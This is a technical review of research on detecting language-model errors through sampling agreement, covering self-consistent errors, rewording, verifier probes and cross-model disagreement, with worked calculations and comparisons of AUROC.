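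Repeated runs were more useful for deciding when to answer than for improving the answer. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to between 87% and 88% for Llama, Claude and GPT-5, which then answered 54% to 62% of the questions. Mehta suggests that an early wrong action makes the rest of a run go wrong, and that several runs often make the same mistake, so a vote cannot correct it.

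The filter raised Gemini's accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%, although Gemini had the highest AUROC in the table. The filter compares only final answers, while Gemini's errors showed up as variation in its actions. Anyone building such a filter for agents should record the actions too.

### Right answers marked wrong

Marking errors helped make consistency look like a bad sign at first on the hardest questions. Mehta found 61 cases in which a model gave consistent answers to a hard question, and the marking program counted 52 of them as wrong. The program ignored capitalization, but it accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer or the reference contained it. It therefore rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the reference was "Pasek & Paul", and "Kelly Osbourne" because the reference was "Kelly Lee Osbourne".

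A single annotator checked the 52 cases and judged about 30% of them correct, so that figure is rough. Marking answers by word overlap instead removed the reversal, and consistent answers to hard questions were 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate than inconsistent ones.

If a model gives the same right answer ten times and the grading program rejects its spelling, the test wrongly records a confident error that the disagreement score missed. When a test records many confident errors, reading a sample of them helps show whether the model really repeats its mistakes. In Mehta's data, about 70% of the 52 cases were actually wrong.

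### How far the evidence reaches

Most of these results come from small open models. The full OpenHalDet comparison covers models with 3 to 14 billion weights, and the main LM-Polygraph comparison covers one with 7 billion and one with 12 billion. The *Nature* study used models with up to 70 billion weights, but they date from 2023, apart from GPT-4, which it used only for the biographies. The newest models with a known version in any of the five studies are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released in 2025.

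The advantage of sampling may shrink in larger models. Li and colleagues also ran Llama 3.3 70B on seven of their data sets. Self-assessment, in which the model is asked whether its answer was correct, had an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.72 for perplexity, 0.71 for stated confidence and 0.67 for the best score based on comparing the samples' text. Even on TriviaQA, where sampling had done very well with smaller models, it had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.86 for self-assessment.

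Mehta also found that the most accurate of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the lowest AUROC. 61% of its errors were on questions where its runs were consistent, compared with 25% for Llama. An AUROC of 0.79 from 2023 models therefore does not reliably predict how well the same score would work on a current model.

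## Errors the model repeats in every sample

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classifies a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if the model repeats it in every sample. The model answers once by greedy decoding and then 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. If the greedy answer is wrong, the error is self-consistent when all 15 samples mean the same thing as it, and varying when even one differs.

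The classification depends on these settings. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all 15 samples will match in only about 46% of tests, so the same error can fall into either group. More samples or a higher temperature would move some errors into the varying group, but not those where the model puts almost all its probability on one wrong answer.

### How well detectors find self-consistent errors

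Tan and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 14 billion weights on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. For each model and question set, they built two tests with the same number of wrong answers. The wrong answers were all self-consistent errors in one test and all varying errors in the other. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, followed by the range over all eight pairings of model and question set.

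| Detection score | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors | Self-consistent, range | Varying, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True), asking the model about its answer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
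| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition of a self-consistent error, because the researchers selected errors that don't vary across samples and then tested a score that measures variation. The score can even do worse than guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose every self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, and so do 92% of the right answers. Each error ties with those right answers, which counts as half, and has lower entropy than the other 8%, which counts as zero. The AUROC is then 0.92/2, or 0.46. As long as every error has zero entropy, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5, however many samples the score uses.

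In the other rows, token probability also does badly, because a model that always gives the same answer usually gives it a high probability. Probes, which read the network's internal values, lose much less, so those values still contain some sign of the error even though the answers do not. Adding a probe on a second model raised the figures further.

A language model judge produced the correctness labels, and people who checked 300 of them disagreed with only one. Faulty reference answers could still inflate the number of self-consistent errors, much as rejected spellings did in Mehta's test of agents.

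### Why the same score can look worse on a larger model

Tan and colleagues also counted self-consistent and varying errors for nine models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5 72B. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a larger model's errors.

AUROC is an average over the wrong answers, so its value for a mixture of the two kinds is

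overall AUROC = s × AUROC on self-consistent errors + (1 − s) × AUROC on varying errors

where s is the share of errors that are self-consistent. Putting in the semantic entropy figures for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ gives an overall AUROC of about 0.80 if 20% of the errors are self-consistent, and about 0.63 if 60% are.

A hypothetical example shows how the share could change that much. Suppose a small model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, and 10 of those errors are self-consistent. A larger model avoids 33 of the 40 varying errors but none of the self-consistent ones, so it makes 17 errors, 59% of which are self-consistent. The uncertainty score detects each kind of error as well as before, but its overall AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.63. Even a filter that caught every varying error would let through 93 of the larger model's answers, 10 of them wrong.

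The calculation assumes that right answers get the same scores in both cases. A larger model's right answers probably vary less, which would make its varying errors easier to detect and make the fall smaller. Still, the calculation offers one possible explanation for Mehta's finding that disagreement had its lowest AUROC on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of the four agents.

### High agreement on hard questions

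Ding's July 2026 audit covers errors that a model repeats in all or nearly all of its samples. For the audit, 53 students collected 265,000 samples from three sizes of gpt-4.1, using 394 questions from GPQA and AIME.

The agreement rate and the correctness of the most common answer had a rank correlation between 0.20 and 0.59, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Without ties, a rank correlation ρ corresponds to an AUROC of

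0.5 + ρ / √(12a(1 − a))

where a is the model's accuracy. That puts the weakest result, for gpt-4.1 on GPQA, at about 0.62 and the strongest, for gpt-4.1-mini on AIME, at about 0.87. Ties make the true values somewhat lower. Agreement was more informative on AIME for every model, probably because wrong answers have a thousand numbers to scatter over instead of three remaining options.

| Results on GPQA | Average agreement rate | Accuracy of the most common answer | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | ECE |
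|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.36 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.30 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, reasoning first | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.22 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.41 |

When at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% interval: 40% to 56%). The smallest model did no better, but gpt-4.1 reached this level of agreement far more often. Multiplying how often gpt-4.1 reached it by the 48% error rate shows that about 37% of its results were both wrong and highly consistent, which is roughly 70% of all its errors. gpt-4.1's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.41 equals the gap between its average agreement rate and its accuracy.

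Random variation in sampling does not explain these errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tested gpt-4.1 found at least 80% agreement among the sampled answers but at most 30% accuracy, even though the students wrote their own prompts.

The data are less reliable because the students took the same course and may have shared code, and because nobody recorded which version of each model answered. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison with known versions, on 48 GPQA questions with 20 samples each. Both models were right on 48% of the questions, but the average agreement rate was 0.89 for gpt-4.1 and 0.82 for gpt-4.1-mini. The ECE was again higher for gpt-4.1, at 0.41 against 0.34, though a test this small could produce that difference by chance. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong reference answer.

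In the same data, agreement had the more modest use of showing when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once the answers had settled needed about 20 samples per question instead of 50, with no change in the error rate of the majority answer. Further samples would only have confirmed the same answers, whether they were right or wrong.

### Reasoning models on an easier test

GPQA may be an unusually bad case. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test and sampled five answers to each question from each model. The six larger models each gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions. Ku concludes that their remaining errors are deterministic, so that voting among samples cannot correct them.

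The study's counts do not support such a strong conclusion. If a vote over five samples corrects the first sample's answer, the samples cannot all have given the same answer.

| Model | Errors in the first sample (approximate) | Corrected by voting | Right answers lost by voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 14 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29 | 14 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 13 | 4 |
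| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 9 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 57 | 11 | 7 |

At least 18 of GPT-5's 28 or so errors varied between samples, and at most 10 were self-consistent. Most of DeepSeek-R1's and QwQ-32B's errors remained after the vote, but some of those may also have varied. Whether most of an accurate model's errors vary or repeat can thus depend on the test, so a designer has to count them on the task at hand. The older LSAT questions may also have been in the models' training data, which would make the answers more uniform than on new questions.

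Consistent errors also occur when the task has a fixed procedure. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on genes and asked for the top 20 among borderline cases. Each model returned the same list in all ten runs. Gemini's list matched the reference exactly, but GPT-5.2's shared only about five genes with it. Claude's shared none, but Claude also failed at simple filtering of the table, so a fault in the set-up may explain its result. The study shows that a model can return the same wrong result in every run, but it used a single table, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

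### Reasoning and the concentration of wrong answers

Reasoning models usually also differ from other models in their training, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, in which written reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Versions with 8 and 32 billion weights each answered 1,171 questions eight times in each mode.

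The main measure, the collision index, is the chance that two randomly chosen wrong samples for the same question give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

collision index = [sum of nₐ(nₐ − 1) over all wrong answers] / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong, four giving 12 and two giving 15. The index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47. It would be 1 if all six gave the same number and 0 if all six differed.

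The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. The table also gives the share of contested questions, defined here as those on which fewer than half of the samples were right. Each cell lists the figure for reasoning off first.

| Question set | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Contested, 8B | Contested, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
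| AIME, mathematics | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
| AMC, mathematics | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA, four options | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro, ten options | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

The index still rose when Althoubi kept only the questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong samples. This restriction tested whether the index rises only because reasoning solves the easier questions and leaves those with a tempting wrong answer. One comparison had too few questions left to use, but the index rose in the other nine, with a median increase of 0.12.

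Some of these comparisons use as few as 12 questions, and most of the nine intervals include zero. The evidence is that the comparisons agree in direction, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same two models and the same questions appear repeatedly. The controlled comparison also covers only one model family.

The concentration of errors matters for voting mainly on contested questions. If three of eight samples are right, voting picks the right answer when the five wrong samples give different answers, but not when they agree. Reasoning makes wrong answers agree more, but it also cut the average share of contested questions from 37% to 14%. That share includes questions with no right sample, which voting cannot correct. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy, both for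 the four reasoning models in the study and for the four without reasoning.

For an uncertainty score, the more direct question is whether the agreement rate still separates right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was slightly lower with reasoning on:

| Model and questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, MATH-500 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 32B, MATH-500 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 8B, other four sets together | 0.87 | 0.81 |
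| Qwen3 32B, other four sets together | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The loss in AUROC is modest, and reasoning did not always lower the AUROC within individual question sets. Pooling the four sets probably raises all the figures in the bottom two rows, because the sets differ in difficulty.

### Weighting votes by confidence

When wrong answers agree, weighting votes by confidence could still help if the wrong answers came with less confidence. Althoubi tested seven such weightings on eight models and five question sets, a total of 280 combinations. The weightings used signals such as token probabilities, entropy, answer length and a probe, and one combined six signals. After correction for the number of tests, no combination was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Without the correction, five combinations had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

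Weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Weighting may have a small benefit that the tests could not detect, but it would matter very little in practice because it changes so few answers. The experiment did not test methods that discard samples before the vote, and it used only eight samples per question.

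### Does longer reasoning scatter errors or concentrate them?

These results seem to contradict Hägele and colleagues, who found that the share of error due to variance rises as models reason for longer. Questions that take more reasoning are also harder, so the researchers then compared samples for the same question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The samples with more reasoning again had the larger variance share, although both groups were about equally accurate.

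Althoubi switched reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning in models that were all reasoning. Their measures also differ, because the collision index ignores right answers while the variance share counts a split between right and wrong answers as scatter. Both measures can rise together, as a hypothetical question with ten samples in each mode shows.

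| | Right | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Collision index | Variance share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.57 | 35% |
| Reasoning on | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |

The variance share here is calculated from squared error, summed over the three possible answers. Without reasoning, the squared bias is 0.8² + 0.6² + 0.2² = 1.04 and the variance is 1 − (0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2²) = 0.56, so variance is 35% of the total of 1.60. With reasoning, both terms are 0.50, so variance is 50% of the total. Its share rises even though the wrong answers are now all the same, because the model now gives the right answer half the time.

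So there is no necessary conflict. Hägele and colleagues also tried giving models a larger reasoning budget, which is closer to switching reasoning on. This slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, but the effect was much smaller than that of natural variation in length. They suggest that a larger budget lets a model catch and correct more of its mistakes.

Variance among the samples will reveal errors when the samples are wrong in different ways or split between right and wrong, but not when reasoning has made them agree on a wrong answer. Neither study tested whether the length of the reasoning could distinguish these two cases.

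### Agreement without any link between samples

Samples from one model with one prompt are independent draws from the same distribution, so they do not influence one another. They agree on a wrong answer when that distribution assigns most of its probability to that answer.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the agreement on wrong answers is accounted for by a model's preference for particular wrong answers on each question. They used some of the model's runs to estimate these preferences, simulated independent votes with them, and compared the result with a held-out run. On five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced practically all of the agreement.

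On Ding's gpt-4.1 data, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The remainder could mean that gpt-4.1 has a further tendency to agree with itself, but the students' different prompts are a simpler explanation. Each prompt slightly changes the model's output distribution, so samples within one run agree more than samples from different runs. When Zhang and colleagues allowed preferences to vary between runs, the simulation more than accounted for the remainder. They acknowledge that they cannot use their data to separate the effect of the model from the effect of how the samples were collected.

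Because the samples are independent, taking more of them can also make a majority vote less accurate. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of nine samples is right about 27% of the time, and a majority of 49 only about 8%. Adding samples makes the vote more likely to match the model's most likely answer, which in this case is wrong.

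### Post-training that concentrates probability

One reason a model puts so much probability on a false answer is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared base and assistant versions of models on 22,267 trivia questions. It counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

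The most useful comparison is between the training stages of Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published the model after each stage. Its answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so changes in length do not distort the probabilities much.

| Training stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
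| After training on example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The first two columns are shares of all questions, and the last is calculated from them. Training made the model more confident in both right and wrong answers, but confident errors grew faster than confident correct answers. The entropy of the first token's distribution fell at every stage, from 3.6 to 1.9.

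Huang and colleagues trace part of this to the loss function used with pairs of answers, which is

loss = −ln σ(βΔ)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, β is a constant, and Δ measures how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the better answer than that of the worse one. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training always puts some pressure on the model to widen the gap. This explains why confidence grows in general, but it does not show that the confidence must end up on false answers. It also cannot explain the increase at the first stage, which uses a different loss.

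Their experiment with a capped version of the loss only partly supports this explanation, because the cap made little difference in a short training run. After eight passes through the training data, a Mistral model made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it. After a single pass, it made 1,591 with the cap and 1,630 without it.

The figures in this paper need caution because its tables disagree. For Mistral 7B, one table shows confident errors rising from 97 to 1,366 between the base and assistant versions, and another shows them rising from 63 to 1,630. One table shows accuracy falling from 52% to 42%, while another shows it rising on both question sets. Confident errors increase in every version of the comparison, but the headline claim of a 10- to 35-fold increase is not reliable.

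Token probability and agreement between samples are different measures. To connect them, Huang and colleagues drew ten samples for each confident error of the assistant models, and 68% of these errors were identical in all ten. Their sampling settings contributed to this result. They sampled only from the most likely tokens that together covered 90% of the probability, so any token with a probability above 0.9 was always chosen.

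They also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on assistant models. The second figure is far below the results of other disagreement tests on assistant models answering trivia, such as 0.75 for Apple's on-device model, so it is safer to conclude only that post-training can make semantic entropy less effective.

### Misconceptions and habits of position

A model can also learn a falsehood from its training text. Tan and colleagues suggest that widespread misconceptions may cause some self-consistent errors, but they did not test this. In Ding's data, gpt-4.1 and Claude models often chose the same wrong option on GPQA. This is consistent with the models learning the same falsehoods from shared training text, but flawed questions would have the same effect.

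Misconceptions are less likely to explain repeated errors about obscure subjects. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Few people hold any belief about a minor novelist's birthplace, so a model has little to copy. A better explanation is that the model lacks the fact and has learned to answer firmly.

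On multiple-choice questions, a model that does not know the answer may favour a particular letter, and all its samples will then agree for a reason unrelated to the content. Ding found signs of this in gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini by shuffling the options. When Ku shuffled the LSAT options, none of the eight reasoning models became significantly less accurate, and none favoured particular letters.

Althoubi argues that a preference for certain answer letters cannot explain why wrong answers agree more often with reasoning on, because the weights were the same with and without reasoning. This argument is not conclusive, since the same weights could favour different letters after a page of reasoning. The mathematics questions are better evidence, because they have no options to choose from and their wrong answers still agreed more often with reasoning on.

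## Sampling across reworded questions and other models

When a model repeats an error in every sample, rewording the question or asking another model may still reveal the error by producing different answers.

### Variance over several wordings

Cox and colleagues spread a fixed number of samples over several wordings of a question:

1. Write several paraphrases. "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" can become "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?"
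2. Sample one or more answers to each paraphrase.
3. Turn every answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings have similar lists.
4. Compute the variance of each position in the lists over all the answers, and add up these variances.

By the law of total variance, the total variance equals the average variance within each wording plus the variance between the wordings' averages.

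Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia five times and answers Sydney every time. When the question is reworded, it answers Canberra four times and Sydney once. If each answer is written as a list with a 1 for the city it names and 0 for every other city, the answers to the first wording have a variance of zero. All ten answers together have a variance of 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. Of this, 0.16 is the average variance within each wording (0 for the first and 0.32 for the second), and the remaining 0.32 is the variance between the wordings.

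Cox and colleagues compared ways of dividing the same number of answers from GPT-3.5. The table gives the AUROC of the total variance.

| Answers per question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions (Google searches) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to one wording | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 1 to each of 6 wordings | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 12 to one wording | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 3 to each of 4 wordings | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 2 to each of 6 wordings | 0.864 | 0.720 |

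Six answers to six wordings did at least as well as twelve answers to one wording. Semantic entropy also improved with rewording, from 0.756 to 0.803 with six answers on TriviaQA, so at least part of the gain comes from the rewording rather than the new score. Using six wordings instead of one raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.79 to 0.84 for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, but by less than one point for the base version. This fits the evidence that post-training concentrates a model's probability on one answer.

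The split between the two parts is easier to misread than the total, because the averages of a few answers differ by chance even if wording has no effect. With w wordings and n answers to each, about (w − 1)/(wn − 1) of the variance falls between wordings by chance. For six wordings with two answers each, that is 45%. The split can't be calculated from only one answer per wording.

Cox and colleagues conclude from the between-wordings share that the chat model is more sensitive to wording than the base model. However, their formula sets the share to 0.5 whenever all the answers to a question match. With few wordings, a model whose answers match more often can get a higher average share for that reason alone.

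### Errors that change with the prompt and errors that persist

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured how often a model's answer to a multiple-choice question depends on the prompt. They tested 16 models and always took the option the model scored highest, so the answer could change only if the prompt did. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they put the options in 20 different orders.

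| Model on Med-HALT | Average accuracy | Questions on which the choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 31.0% |

Both models' accuracy varied by less than half a point between orders, so accuracy does not show how the models differ. Llama 3 made the same choice in all 20 orders on 69% of the questions. It can have been right every time on at most about 35%, so it must have made the same wrong choice every time on at least 34%, and reordering would not reveal those errors.

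On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, most errors persisted. One question asks who first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement. The answer is Claudette Colvin, but Llama 3 8B Instruct kept choosing the more famous Rosa Parks. These results are not entirely comparable with those on Med-HALT, because the TruthfulQA prompts differed only in the order of six worked examples, a milder change than reordering the options.

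Ganesh and colleagues also argue that existing detection methods detect consistency rather than correctness. They tested four scores that need no repeated sampling, such as perplexity, on three question sets. The average score differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of score and question set, and between right and wrong answers in 6. The scores were therefore somewhat related to correctness, though not on TruthfulQA, where none of the four differences between right and wrong answers was significant.

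Ding had gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1 each answer 48 GPQA questions 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. The accuracy of gpt-4.1-mini's most common answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29, and that of gpt-4.1 from 0.46 to 0.39. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of the questions with gpt-4.1-mini and 56% with gpt-4.1. Much of the agreement among answers sampled with one order therefore depended on that order.

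The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. Both models chose option D too rarely, but this cannot explain the fall by itself, because the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters in the original order. The 95% intervals for gpt-4.1-mini also overlap, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65 before shuffling and from 0.19 to 0.41 after.

### Rewordings that change the question

Reordering a question's options usually preserves its meaning, but paraphrasing it may not. If the question about the bus seat becomes "Who famously refused to give up her seat?", Rosa Parks is a right answer. A model can then answer both versions correctly but differently, and the score wrongly marks the model as uncertain.

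Ganesh and colleagues did not check whether the automatic paraphrases they used on two of their question sets kept the original meaning. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, filtered their paraphrases in three ways. They removed those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, asked GPT-4.1-mini whether both versions requested the same information, and used an entailment model to check that each version entailed the other. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and judged that 92% to 98% had the same meaning, depending on the question set.

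If 2% to 8% of paraphrases are faulty and the faults are independent, a set of six paraphrases for one question has an 11% to 39% chance of including at least one faulty one.

Faghih and colleagues then ran 13 models with greedy decoding, so that only the wording varied. GPT-4.1's answers changed between right, wrong and not attempted on 30% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, 15% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K and 8% of the problems in MATH-500. Some of these changes may come from faulty paraphrases. Every model's average accuracy on GSM8K fell by three to six points, which could be because some paraphrases damaged the problems or because the models had seen the original wording in training.

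None of these experiments measured how many self-consistent errors change when the question is reworded. The evidence that rewording helps is the higher AUROC over all errors, and the persistent errors on Med-HALT and TruthfulQA suggest that many self-consistent errors will remain.

### A probe on a second model

Another model has different training, so it may not share the first model's mistake. Tan and colleagues use a second model, the verifier, without asking it to answer the question:

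1. The first model answers the question by greedy decoding.
2. A probe reads the first model's internal values at the last token of the answer and gives an error score, s₁.
3. The verifier processes the same question and answer, and a separate probe reads its internal values and gives a second error score, s₂.
4. The final score is (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂, with λ between 0 and 1.

Both probes learn from answers labelled right or wrong, and choosing λ requires additional labelled answers. The table shows the AUROC averaged over four models and two question sets.

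| Probe | Self-consistent errors, one model | With verifier | Varying errors, one model | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The verifier helped most with self-consistent errors, which semantic entropy could not detect. But the method does not measure variance or disagreement, and part of its gain probably comes from using a more capable model. For answers from Qwen2.5 7B to science questions, the first model's probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone had 0.874, and combining the two added about 0.005. With Qwen2.5 72B as the verifier, the best λ was 1, which leaves out the first model's probe. Small verifiers with 3 billion weights raised the AUROC by about 0.01 to 0.02.

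The verifier's half of the method uses only the text of the answer from the model being checked, so a designer can apply it to a closed model. The designer still needs labelled answers and a verifier whose internal values are accessible.

### Comparing answers from several models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, need neither labels nor internal values. Their score samples answers from several models and compares them with those of the model under test:

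within-model uncertainty = average of [1 − s(answer, answer)] over pairs of the tested model's own answers

total uncertainty = average of [1 − s(answer, other answer)] over pairs of one answer from the tested model and one from a model in the comparison group

Here s is the similarity of two answers, computed from their embeddings. The researchers subtract the within-model part from the total and call the difference epistemic uncertainty. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, which happens when a model gives inconsistent answers that are more similar to the other models' answers than to one another.

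Suppose the tested model always names Sydney as Australia's capital. Of four other models, three always say Canberra and one always says Sydney. If s is 1 when two answers name the same city and 0 otherwise, the within-model uncertainty is 0 and the total is 0.75. If three of the four say Sydney instead, the total falls to 0.25 and the error will probably go undetected.

The main experiment used five models with 7 to 9 billion weights from different developers and 100 prompts from each of ten tasks. It compared ten samples from the tested model with two from each of the five. Averaged over the models, the AUROC was:

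| Task | Ten samples, one model | Two samples, five models |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, combining facts | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| CoQA, questions in a conversation | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| German–English translation | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA, trivia | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The gain on HotpotQA is the most convincing of the large gains because each model made between 29 and 42 errors. On CoQA and translation, accuracy was so high that each model made only three to nine errors. Popular misconceptions shared across models would explain the small gain on TruthfulQA, though Hamidieh and colleagues attribute it to the variety of valid answers.

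Weaker models in the group can also make the score worse. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, but its AUROC there fell from 0.73 to 0.63, possibly because the other models' wrong answers disagreed with its right ones. Copies of the tested model with random noise in their weights gave smaller gains than models from other developers. Like the members of a weight ensemble built on one base model, such copies tend to share the original model's errors.

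The method also raised the AUROC on SimpleQA for two larger commercial models, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### How often different models share an error

Comparing models works only if they tend to make different mistakes, and two findings seem to conflict on whether they do. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions and found that models from the two companies often chose the same wrong option.

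| Compared with gpt-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The chance figures allow for each model's preference for certain letters. The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus.

The two percentages have different denominators. Tan and colleagues divided by all of the first model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the second model got right. Ding divided only by the questions both models got wrong. If gpt-4.1 was wrong on about half of the 46 questions, as it was in the wider study, it shared roughly 25% to 40% of its errors with each Claude model.

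That is still well above 9.6%, but the tasks differ too. A GPQA question has only three wrong options, so two models that are both wrong will often pick the same one by chance. Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions, where two unrelated guesses at a name or date rarely match, so even 9.6% may be far more than chance. They also counted an error as shared only if the second model repeated it consistently. Faulty reference answers may add to the overlap on GPQA, where all four models got six of the 46 questions wrong.

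To see how much the overlap matters, suppose a model answers 100 questions with complete consistency and gets 20 wrong, and a second model agrees with 90% of the first model's right answers.

| Wrong answers the second model shares | Answers both models give | Wrong among them | Answers flagged | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74 | 2 (3%) | 26 | 18 (69%) |
| 40% | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |

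The second model helps in both cases, reducing the error rate among accepted answers from 20% to 3% in one and 10% in the other. Agreement would be nearly conclusive if the two models' errors were independent, but Ding's data are a reason not to assume independence. The designer has to use labelled answers to measure how much the errors overlap on the task at hand.

### The cost of each check

The table compares the checks with drawing ten more samples from one model.

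| Check | Answers to generate | Further costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten samples, one wording | 10 | none |
| Ten samples, reordered options | 10 | almost none |
| Ten samples, five paraphrases | 10 | writing the paraphrases, then 5 judge calls and 10 entailment checks |
| Two samples from each of five models | 10 | loading or paying for the other models |
| Probe on a second model | 0 | one pass through the second model, plus labelled answers for training |

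The paraphrase row is based on using the same filters as Faghih and colleagues. Hamidieh and colleagues measured 392 seconds for the five-model check on one graphics processor, compared with 244 seconds for ten samples from one model. Loading the other models accounted for most of the difference. Using five processors in parallel reduced the five-model check to 78 seconds, but splitting the ten single-model samples across five processors could also have saved time.

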